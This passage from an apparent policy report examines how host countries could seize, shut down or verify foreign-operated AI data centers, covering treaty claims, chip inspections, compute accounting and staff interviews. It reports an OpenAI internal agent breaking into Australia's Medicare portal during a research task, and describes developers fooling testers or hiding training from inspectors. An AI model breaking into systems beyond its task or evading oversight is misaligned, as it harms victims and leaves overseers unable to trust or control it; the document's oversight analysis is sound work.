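Nexperia's head office was in the Netherlands, which gave the Dutch state an advantage that most hosts of AI data centers lack. If Portugal took over the data center at Sines, its position would be closer to that of Nexperia's Chinese subsidiary. It would have the building, the machines and some of the workers, while people abroad controlled the software and most of the records.

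The subsidiary recovered, but it had experienced staff, paying customers and a large domestic chip industry that could supply wafers. Portugal could not so easily replace a missing AI model with one from a local supplier, and it would also have to replace the operator's software.

A government order to keep equipment in the country should work about as well for accelerators as for Nexperia's machines, since both have to leave by truck, ship or plane. The order would do little to keep a model in the country, because a one-terabyte file takes about 13 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, and the developer probably has copies abroad already.

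Taking over a local subsidiary's shares would not necessarily give a host state access to information either, because the records could be at the operator's headquarters. Wingtech still owns Nexperia but says it has had no access to the systems of Nexperia's subsidiaries outside China since September 2025. Wingtech's auditor refused to approve its 2025 accounts because of the missing evidence, according to Techzine's *Wingtech demands billions from the Dutch due to Nexperia interference*.

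### Remote cut-offs: Nayara Energy and the International Criminal Court

Nexperia's head office cut off its own employees. A technology company can also cut off customers in other countries, sometimes because of sanctions that their governments have not adopted.

In July 2025 the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner almost half owned by the Russian state company Rosneft. Days later, Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara. Nayara said it had lost access to its own data and to software it had paid for. It asked the Delhi High Court to intervene, arguing that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension and that Microsoft had acted on its own interpretation of the sanctions. Microsoft restored the services about a week after suspending them, and said it was talking to the EU about keeping them available.

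Because the services returned before the court ruled, it is hard to tell whether the lawsuit, the talks or something else led to their return. Neither India nor Microsoft's home government had imposed the sanctions. A host that studies only the laws of an operator's home state could therefore miss another government able to interrupt the service.

The second case concerns Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, whom President Trump sanctioned in February 2025. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's e-mail address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft replied that it had never ceased or suspended its services to the court, and that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official.

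These accounts conflict less than they appear to. Microsoft denies cutting off the court, but not that Khan lost access. Its statement leaves unclear whether Microsoft or the court's own staff disconnected him. That matters for judging Microsoft's conduct, but it made little difference to Khan, who could no longer use the account.

Both cases involved office software, not AI accelerators, but an AI operator has similar power through its control plane. It could close one hospital's account while leaving the rest of a data center running, or lock local administrators out of every server. Moving the servers onto the host's territory does not prevent either action. The host would need a local company able to run the servers without the operator's software, or at least a second provider for its essential services.

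### Holding a data center for a day, a week and several months

Suppose Portugal had a law that let it take over the data center at Sines in an emergency, and officials arrived to do so. The table assumes that Nscale and Microsoft would not cooperate.

| Time | What Portugal would hold | What it would probably lack |
|---|---|---|
| First day | The building, power and cooling, about 12,600 GPUs, and any logs or disks on site | Administrator credentials, encryption keys and records abroad |
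| After a week | The same equipment, plus copies of readable files and statements from local staff | Remote support, software updates, and tenants who had moved their work elsewhere |
| After several months | A site that Portugal might be able to run with its own software | The original models, a reliable supply of spare parts, and enough engineers who knew the system |

As in the takeover described earlier, the companies could shut down servers and close accounts from abroad on the first day, before officials had found the right technician to question. Encrypted weights would probably remain unreadable.

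A week later, missing updates would not yet have stopped the machines, but the officials might be unable to fix a newly discovered security flaw. They would also need people who understood Nscale's scheduler, and Start Campus's engineers might not understand it. Portugal could order local staff to help, but not Microsoft's engineers in the United States.

Spare parts would become a problem more slowly. If one GPU in 20 failed each year, Sines would lose about 50 a month, and more than 97% of its GPUs would still work after six months. A broken network switch or coolant pump could stop many healthy GPUs at once, so the officials would need to worry about those parts first. They might also struggle to buy replacements if the seizure breached an American chip licence.

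Portugal could eventually erase the servers and install its own software and an openly available model. That would give its universities or hospitals computing power, but would not restore the service Microsoft's customers had used. Erasing the servers would also destroy evidence, so an investigator looking for traces of an illegal training run would have to copy the disks first. A government in a hurry to use the chips might not want to wait for that.

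Stopping the site would be much easier than running it, because nobody needs a password or a copy of the model to switch off the electricity. The officials would have to cut the grid connection and get the building's engineers to disconnect the backup batteries and generators. Both the grid company and Start Campus operate in Portugal, so the government could enforce such an order without help from Nscale or Microsoft.

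A shutdown would stop whatever the site was computing, but Portugal would still not know what that was. The developer could resume a training run elsewhere if it had saved a recent copy of the model and had enough chips. An inspection requires, above all, readable records and people who can explain them. Cutting the power clears the servers' working memory, so a host should do it before an inspection only if letting the site run is more dangerous than losing that data.

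### What a shutdown could cost

A foreign owner may be able to claim compensation under an investment treaty, an agreement in which states promise to protect each other's investors. An international tribunal hears the claim instead of the host's courts. Quinn Emanuel's *AI Data Center Buildout*, a law firm's note advertising its services to investors, counts at least 2,608 investment agreements in force. These agreements commonly forbid states from taking an investment without compensation, treating it arbitrarily or discriminating against its foreign owner.

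Protection depends on the treaty and on which company owns the investment. An operator whose home country has no treaty with the host may still be covered if it invests through a company in a country that has one. The building's owner, the servers' owner and the lenders might each have a separate claim. Tribunals usually award money, so one would be more likely to order Portugal to pay compensation for closing Sines than to order it to reopen the site.

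Seizure or permanent closure would be the riskiest choice. A temporary shutdown is easier to defend, especially if the same rule applies to domestic companies and the host follows a fair procedure. Many treaties also have exceptions for essential security. Some treaties let the state judge for itself whether an exception applies, while others let the tribunal review the state's decision.

A state can also be liable for a pause if it does little with the time. Ontario stopped offshore wind development because of scientific uncertainty, although it already had a contract with an American-owned company, Windstream. The tribunal awarded Windstream C$25.2 million, finding that the government had done relatively little to resolve the uncertainty and had left the company in limbo. A host that closes an AI data center because it suspects a dangerous training run should therefore start investigating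 immediately and set a date for deciding whether the site may reopen.

The sums can be much larger. After Germany decided to close its nuclear plants early, the Swedish energy company Vattenfall claimed €4.3 billion and settled for €1.425 billion. Huawei has brought a claim against Sweden for excluding its equipment from 5G networks on security grounds, and the case was still pending when Quinn Emanuel wrote its note. The Huawei case is probably a better guide for AI than the energy cases, because the tribunal has to consider a state's security argument about foreign digital equipment.

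Wingtech has announced a treaty claim against the Netherlands and puts the damage at more than $8 billion. Onno Hennis, a lawyer cited by Techzine, thinks a tribunal is unlikely to award the full amount. He points out that the Dutch state could blame much of the damage on the court's measures instead of the minister's order. This defence might not help the state much, because international law generally treats a country's courts as part of the state.

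Treaty claims take years, but retaliation can begin within days. China imposed its export controls on Nexperia four days after the Dutch order. If Portugal seized American-operated servers, Washington could delay chips for other Portuguese data centers or threaten tariffs. The operator could also reduce services elsewhere in the country, though it would lose customers. Some of these losses would fall on people uninvolved in the dispute, as happened when Honda ran short of chips.

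Future investors might also stay away or demand better terms. The Nexperia case offers little evidence of how large this effect would be. Karremans emphasized that the order was exceptional, and a company with no plans to move production out of Europe might see little risk to itself. A host that closed data centers often, or without explaining its reasons, could expect a stronger reaction.

### The influence of an unused power

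The power to stop a site may help a host even if the host never uses it. Quinn Emanuel argues that a host has more bargaining power after construction than before, because the operator cannot move the site. That seems right for threats to stop the site, but a host is still better off demanding records or inspections before the chips arrive.

The value of the equipment gives some idea of how much pressure a shutdown could exert. At the price Indosat paid for the racks that INF Tech uses in Jakarta, the 175 racks at Sines would cost about $550 million. If they lost their value evenly over four years, each idle day would cost roughly $375,000, before any refunds to customers. Microsoft could absorb that for months, but Nscale might find it much harder. Threatening a shutdown would work best against the company that could least afford one, which might not be the company that broke the rule.

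The Dutch government sees value in keeping its power to intervene available. In December 2025, a month after suspending the order, Karremans told parliament that the cabinet was holding the order in reserve. He had earlier written that Nexperia showed no sign of continuing the conduct that led to the order. But the court had already suspended Zhang by then, so the change in conduct is weak evidence that the threat of a new order was working. Wingtech and the Chinese subsidiary, which had most of what they needed in China, kept resisting the head office.

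If Portugal threatened to close a site that served its hospitals, the threat would be as hard to believe as one to cut off every Indian cardholder. Portugal could instead prepare smaller penalties, such as closing one hall for a day, and arrange replacement services for essential users. Even then, the threat of penalties would do little to deter a secret training run if the operator expected nobody to detect it.

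Portugal could write these penalties into the permit before the operator invests, along with the conditions for closing a hall, the time allowed for an investigation and the company's right to appeal. This would make the state's response more predictable for tenants and lenders. It should also weaken a later treaty claim, because tribunals consider what the investor knew about the regulatory risks and what the state had specifically promised.

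## Which AI safety conditions a host can check without the operator

A host that writes penalties into a permit also needs a way to detect violations. For some conditions, the grid company or the planning office already holds the evidence. For others, nearly all of it is in the operator's or the developer's own files, and a host that doubts a report may have nothing to compare it with.

### Eight conditions and the evidence for them

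The table grades eight conditions by what a host could check if the operator were willing to file a false report. A host that installs instruments inside a data center still depends partly on the operator, because it needs consent or a legal order to get in. The main exception is a meter on the grid company's side of the connection.

| Condition | Evidence needed | Who holds it | How a false report could come to light | Grade |
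|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on the site's capacity, in megawatts | Power use, grid connection, cooling equipment | Grid company, planning authority, building's owner | The meter shows more power than the operator reported | Visible from outside |
| Chip inventory | Serial numbers and a count of the racks | Operator, chip supplier, customs | Inspectors count a random sample and compare it with import papers | Checkable with instruments the host installs, plus entry for inspectors |
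| No training run above a FLOP threshold | Number of chips, hours and speed for each job | Operator and tenant | The log leaves chip-hours unexplained, or a power meter picks up the rhythm of training | Not reliably checkable today |
| Pause in training while the site serves users | Proof of what every chip is doing | Operator and developer | A power meter or the traffic between racks suggests training | Not reliably checkable today |
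| Safety tests before a model is used | Test results, and proof that users get the tested model | Developer | The host's own tests give different results, or an employee speaks up | Checkable only with the operator's records or staff |
| Secure storage of weights | Rules for releasing keys, access logs, staff permissions | Developer and operator | Auditors manage to break in, or a stolen copy appears | Checkable only with the operator's records or staff |
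| Prompt incident reports | Logs of what the model did and when staff noticed | Developer, and sometimes the victim | The victim or an employee reports the incident first | Checkable only with the operator's records or staff |
| No service to barred customers | Customers' names, owners and account use | Operator and resellers | A supplier's or bank's records name someone else | Checkable only with the operator's records or staff |

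Some of the grades depend on how the host words the condition. A cap in megawatts is easy to check, but a cap on operations per second is harder, because an operator can install faster chips without drawing more power. A host can see from outside whether a pause has shut down the whole site, and it can also confirm from outside that a site complies with a FLOP threshold if the site is too small to exceed it.

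The grade for secure storage covers only the copy of the model in the host's country. An auditor in Portugal can examine who may use the keys there, but cannot rule out that the developer has a badly protected copy elsewhere. Customer lists have a similar gap if a front company with genuine papers could rent the chips, as in Malaysia.

### Random inspections of chips

Research on checking AI rules mostly imagines two governments that have signed a treaty, but several of the methods could also work between a host and a foreign company. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed an early scheme for finding forbidden training runs. (Chinchilla is a language model from 2022.)

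Under this scheme, each chip's firmware would occasionally copy the model weights in its memory, at random moments so that the owner could not swap in other numbers just beforehand. The owner would store the copy, and the chip would store a fingerprint of it. The owner would also have to keep a transcript of every training run, containing the data, settings and intermediate weights.

Inspectors would then pick chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for tampering and read the stored fingerprints of model weights. For each fingerprint, the owner would have to produce a transcript of a training run that leads to those weights. Shavit thinks it plausible, though unproven, that nobody could invent a different run that ends in exactly the same weights.

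The number of chips to inspect in each period is

s = (M / T) × log(1 − p) / log[1 − (H / aTC)(1 − e^(−fM))]

M is the length of the period in days, T is the length of the training run in days, and p is the desired chance of catching the run. H is the FLOP threshold. The owner has C chips, each of which can perform a operations per day and saves an average of f snapshots per day. H / aTC is the smallest share of the chips that the run could use, and 1 − e^(−fM) is the chance that a chip saved at least one snapshot during the period.

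The Johor site in the Malaysian example has 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, the forbidden run lasts a year, and each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average. The run needs at least 3.2% of the chips, and about 95% of chips save a snapshot in a 30-day period. Inspectors would need to examine only about six chips a month for a 90% chance of catching the run. This figure applies to runs that reach at least twice the threshold, because a snapshot cannot prove a violation until the run has passed the threshold.

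The inspections would therefore be cheap, but the firmware is a much bigger obstacle. The chipmaker would have to write it and refuse to approve versions without the logging function, so Malaysia would need Nvidia's help as well as the operator's. Chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit had no reliable way for the firmware to distinguish that work from training. Some chips would have to be exempt, and inspectors would learn nothing about those from the scheme.

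Shavit suggests treating a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit. That is reasonable if the operator agreed to the inspections in its permit. Without such an agreement, the operator might refuse for an innocent reason, such as having promised its customers confidentiality.

### Six layers of checks

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) breaks verification into four claims that an inspector has to confirm: the developer's declared work happened as described, that work complied with the rules, the known data centers did no other large-scale work, and nobody has a hidden data center. A cheater will target whichever claim is easiest to fake, so the scheme's reliability depends on its weakest check.

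The paper proposes six kinds of checks, which it calls layers. Each layer is meant to confirm all four claims, sometimes with help from other methods, so that the scheme can still work if one layer fails. The table adapts the layers to a host and a foreign operator. A mutually trusted facility is a computer room that both sides trust to produce accurate results without leaking the developer's secrets.

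| Layer | Cooperation the host would need | Mutually trusted facility |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside the chips | The chipmaker builds them and the operator leaves them on | Not necessarily, but both sides must trust the chips |
| Taps on the network between chips | The operator admits the devices and shares any encryption keys | Needed to analyse the data |
| Power meters and other physical sensors | The operator admits them, unless they are outside the site, and declares its work | Needed to re-run the declared work |
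| Whistleblower programmes | The employer lets staff meet the regulator, although staff can also come forward on their own | Not needed |
| Interviews with staff | The employer sends its staff, or the host summons those on its territory | Not needed |
| National intelligence | None from the operator | Not needed |

Baker and colleagues expect that determined cheaters could get around the first three layers until researchers solve a long list of technical problems. Chip security has a poor record. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related security features. The last three layers need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work. The paper draws on 18 expert interviews, and RAND published it as a working paper before formal peer review.

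Intelligence gathering is the only layer that needs nothing from the operator. Baker and colleagues suggest that states with weak intelligence services could rely on stronger ones. But the strongest service available to Portugal or Malaysia may belong to the operator's home state.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical access can often replace technology that does not exist yet. For example, an inspector who is allowed to read all the code on a cluster does not need a special chip that reports what the cluster is doing. They assume that the party trying to cheat is a rich and skilled government. A company is usually a weaker opponent, so a host might do better than they expect, unless the home government helps the company hide something.

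One method is compute accounting. The operator declares what its chips did, the inspector confirms as much of this as possible, and the two sides check whether the unconfirmed chip-hours would be enough for a forbidden training run.

The 12,600 GPUs at Sines provide about 9.1 million GPU-hours in a 30-day month. At a third of the peak speed that Epoch AI estimated, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs about 1.7 million GPU-hours. Portugal could therefore rule out such a run within the month if it accounted for at least 82% of the chips' time. But if a developer spread the run over a year, it would use about 1.5% of the available GPU-hours, and Portugal would have to account for 98.5% of the chips' time to rule it out.

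Few accounts will be that complete. Scher and Thiergart point out that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. A developer might truthfully declare a run of 10²⁵ operations when the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. An inspector who accepted repeated calculations as the explanation for the gap would also have to accept it from a developer that had used the extra 0.5 × 10²⁵ operations for something else.

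Physical sensors could help check the total. Baker and colleagues would look for declared work that runs suspiciously slowly, chips that draw more power than that work requires, and power patterns that do not match the declared work. But *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* found that a single chip can hide a lot of computation even when energy readings are perfect.

### Re-running the declared work

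An inspector can test a developer's declaration about a training run by repeating part of the work. The developer hands over the code, the data and the versions of the weights it saved during training. The inspector picks a few segments at random, reruns each one from its saved starting weights and checks whether it leads to the next saved version.

Suppose a developer declares a 72-day training run and saves the weights every hour, which gives 1,728 segments. An inspector who repeated 20 of them would redo just over 1% of the original computation. If a tenth of the segments were false, the inspector would have an 88% chance of picking at least one false one. Baker and colleagues warn that a dishonest developer might be able to fake segments that pass this test, so the inspector would need further checks.

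An honest repetition can also give slightly different numbers. Chips round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the answer. Some models also process a question differently depending on which others arrive with it. Baker and colleagues suggest recording the random choices, repeating whole batches of questions, and using whole-number arithmetic, in which the order of addition need not matter.

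The same approach works for a chatbot if the developer keeps users' prompts. Storing them would add roughly 0.01% to the cost of running the model, Baker and colleagues estimate, but it would create the kind of archive that worries human-rights groups in China. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping the prompts for only a few days or keeping a small random sample.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a method for customers to check whether a provider is running the model they pay for. The provider records intermediate results as the model processes a question, and the customer recomputes a selected part inside an enclave. A host regulator could use the same method, but it depends entirely on the provider's records.

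Someone also has to own the computers that repeat the work. Baker and colleagues propose a "trusted cluster" of machines that the inspector brings and protects from tampering. The developer controls the room around them and lets little more than a verdict out. The room may need metal shielding to block radio signals. Portugal might have suitable chips in a public supercomputer, but persuading an American developer to bring its weights there would be much harder.

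Even if all this worked, re-running would test only the work the developer had declared. If the developer left out a second training run, there would be no declared segments of it to re-run.

### Watching the network

A device on the network could record random samples of the data that racks exchange during training. An inspector would compare the samples with what the declared work should produce.

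A device that covered every chip would need new hardware, because the fastest connections are proprietary and often built into the chip's package. A device between racks is more practical but misses the traffic within each rack. With either device, the host can read the traffic only if it is unencrypted or the operator shares the keys. A developer that uses confidential computing to protect its weights could therefore leave the host with unreadable samples.

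*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a gateway that would collect a cluster's traffic in a way both sides could trust. The design is schematic and is not meant to find undeclared chips elsewhere.

Scher and Thiergart prefer to limit the traffic instead of reading it. They would divide a cluster into groups of, for example, 128 chips and give each group a connection to the rest of the world that is fast enough to carry text to and from users but too slow for large-scale training. Inspectors could check the cables and watch them with cameras without seeing any code. Scher and Thiergart think a government could introduce such limits within a year, using existing equipment.

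### Asking the staff

Large AI projects are hard to keep secret because so many people work on them. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. A secret training run would involve fewer people, but it would still need engineers, managers and perhaps the staff who run the cluster.

In the proposed whistleblower programme, employees would confidentially read what their employer had declared about their work, then meet the regulator in person. Every meeting would last the same amount of time, so the employer could not tell who had reported something. The regulator could pay rewards, but only for claims it had independently confirmed.

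A regulator can interview staff usefully without a willing informant, by asking several people the same questions and looking for contradictions. The company may object that staff could reveal trade secrets, so both sides would agree on the questions in advance. The company could still confine a forbidden project to a few loyal people, and automation may reduce the number it needs.

A host's main problem is that most of these people live abroad. The technicians at Sines may know that a hall was unusually busy, but the researchers who would know why are probably in the United States. Portugal could reward an engineer in California for a report, but it could not stop her employer from dismissing her. It could, however, require the operator to keep someone in Portugal who has access to the job logs and must answer for them under Portuguese law.

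### Testing the model that users get

If a host tests a public chatbot through an ordinary account, a dishonest developer might recognize the testers from their questions or network addresses and give them safer answers, as Baker and colleagues point out. The tests would also miss models that the developer uses only internally.

The host can test a model before release only if the developer provides it. Confidential computing can let an inspector run tests without seeing the weights, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has piloted this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy-technology organization. The host must then confirm that users get the model that was tested. Attestation could show this, but *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documents a service that runs its models with attestation. The paper estimates that companies could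 adapt existing technology to do this within two or three years if a regulator required it.

### A promise to pause training in Portugal

Suppose an American developer uses all 175 racks at a data center like the one at Sines, partly for training and partly for a chatbot. After a safety scare, it promises Portugal that it will stop training there for 90 days but keep the chatbot running, and Portugal wants to check that it keeps this promise.

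Portugal first has to define training. If the promise covers only large new models, the developer can keep fine-tuning the chatbot. Portugal therefore asks for a pause in all computation that changes a model's weights.

The simplest check is to switch off whatever the chatbot does not need. If the chatbot needs 105 racks at its busiest, the developer can turn off the other 70. At 130 kilowatts per rack, that should cut the site's peak demand by about 9 megawatts, which the grid company can confirm. Inspectors can then seal the 70 racks.

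The other 105 racks are harder to check because they have spare capacity when users are asleep. If half of their GPUs were free for eight hours a night, the developer would have about 2.7 million GPU-hours over the 90 days. At a third of peak speed, that is enough for a training run of about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

A fast meter at the grid connection might detect training at night from its regular changes in power draw, although Kimpson and colleagues tested this only in simulations. Probes on the chips would give more detail, but the same researchers found that the probes can miss training if the developer corrupts the reference recording.

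Portugal could also limit each 72-GPU rack's external network traffic, for example to 100 megabits per second. A rack generating 100,000 tokens a second, at about five bytes each, would need only 4 megabits per second. But to train a trillion-weight model across several racks, each rack would have to send about a terabyte of weight changes at every exchange. This would take 22 hours under the limit, compared with about a second without it. Even if the data were compressed a hundredfold, each exchange would take 13 minutes.

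The limit would make an ordinary large training run impractical, though Scher and Thiergart warn that better methods for training across slow connections could make the limit less effective. It would also hinder a chatbot that produced images or video. It would not affect training inside a single rack, which would need more than two and a half years to perform 10²⁵ FLOP but could do a lot of fine-tuning in 90 days.

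The racks could also help train a model without changing any weights in Portugal. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many trial answers, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. The Portuguese racks could generate the answers and send them to another country, where the developer would adjust the weights. The outgoing traffic would be text, like the chatbot's.

For a fuller check, Portugal would need the developer's help. The developer could use attestation to prove that every rack was running an approved program with no training function, hand over its job logs and let inspectors question the staff who run the cluster. With all of this and the traffic limit, Portugal could be fairly confident that nobody was running a large training job at the site. If the developer refused, Portugal would have only the electricity readings and whatever its inspectors could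 see in the halls.

### Training that moves abroad

Suppose the developer keeps its promise in Portugal but copies the half-trained model to a data center in Texas the day before the pause and continues training there. In Portugal, the sealed racks stay off, the traffic stays low and the job logs are accurate, just as they would be if the developer had stopped training everywhere. No check in Portugal can distinguish the two cases, however good the instruments are.

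After 90 days the developer might install a better model in Portugal. A fingerprint of the weights would show that the model had changed, but not when or where the developer had trained it. Portugal could forbid the use of any model trained during the pause and demand the training records. But it would be asking a US company for evidence about a US site, and the developer could still be training another model that it never planned to offer in Portugal.

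A local pause can still help if the danger is local, for example if Portugal doubts that the site can protect a new model's weights from theft. It does much less to delay a dangerous model that the developer can train elsewhere.

A worldwide pause would need checks in every country with enough chips. Baker and colleagues would have inspectors follow random samples of chips from the factory until their destruction, to prevent anyone from assembling a large hidden cluster. They also suggest that a treaty could expect host governments to notice violations on their territory before international inspectors do, and treat failure to report one as a sign of complicity. That inference would be unfair to a host like Malaysia, whose trade ministry lacked details of data centers' Chinese customers. A treaty would first have to give hosts access to the operators' records.

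### How Australia learned about the Medicare portal

Incident reports depend even more directly on disclosure. On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. The agent was an internal version without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. When it couldn't get some information from the portal, it got the server to run its instructions, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It read parts of internal program files and created a small test file.

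OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor. But the government did not know about the break-in for 84 days. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that OpenAI discovered it only when reviewing its models' behaviour after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July.

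| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally |
| 10 September | OpenAI e-mails an address that the agency running Medicare provides for tips from the public |
| 11 September | The agency's security team sees the e-mail, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in the portal |
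| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute find out |

OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. If Australia had required companies to report such incidents within three days of discovery, it would have heard about this one by 15 August, almost four weeks earlier. To shorten the eight weeks before OpenAI noticed, Australia would also have had to require developers to monitor their agents as they work.

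Australia was the victim in this incident, but a government hosting the agent's servers would have known no more than Australia did. A power meter would have shown a model running normally, and a chip inventory would have been correct. To find the incident, the host would have needed OpenAI's logs and the means to search them. OpenAI's review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".

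The victim of a break-in can sometimes provide a second source of evidence, which is seldom available for a secret training run. The hacked Australian health portal was a government system, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the investigation would also examine why the government had not detected the intrusion. Better monitoring of the portal might have caught it in June, but would not detect an incident that stayed inside the developer's own network, such as a model's failed attempt to copy its weights.

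### What the EU can demand from a developer

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies to companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, wherever they have their headquarters or servers. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. Developers of such models must also test them, protect them against theft and report serious incidents.

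The Commission can demand documents and information from these developers. If the answers are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model and request access to it through its normal interface or to its source code. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer that supplies false information or refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

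The Commission can use these powers to get some of the evidence that Portugal could not get by inspecting Sines. If a developer moved its training to Texas and then offered the model in Europe, the Commission could ask how much computation the training had used and test the model. A host outside the EU, such as Malaysia, could pass a similar law, but developers would have less reason to obey it if they could do without its market.

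The Act still relies on the developer's records, so the Commission needs a way to detect false ones. The Act covers models that a company offers in the EU and largely excludes research and development before a model reaches the market. A developer that trained a model at Sines and used it only inside its own company might have very few obligations to the Commission. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal was internal, so it is uncertain whether the Act's duty to report incidents would have covered a similar attack on a European government.
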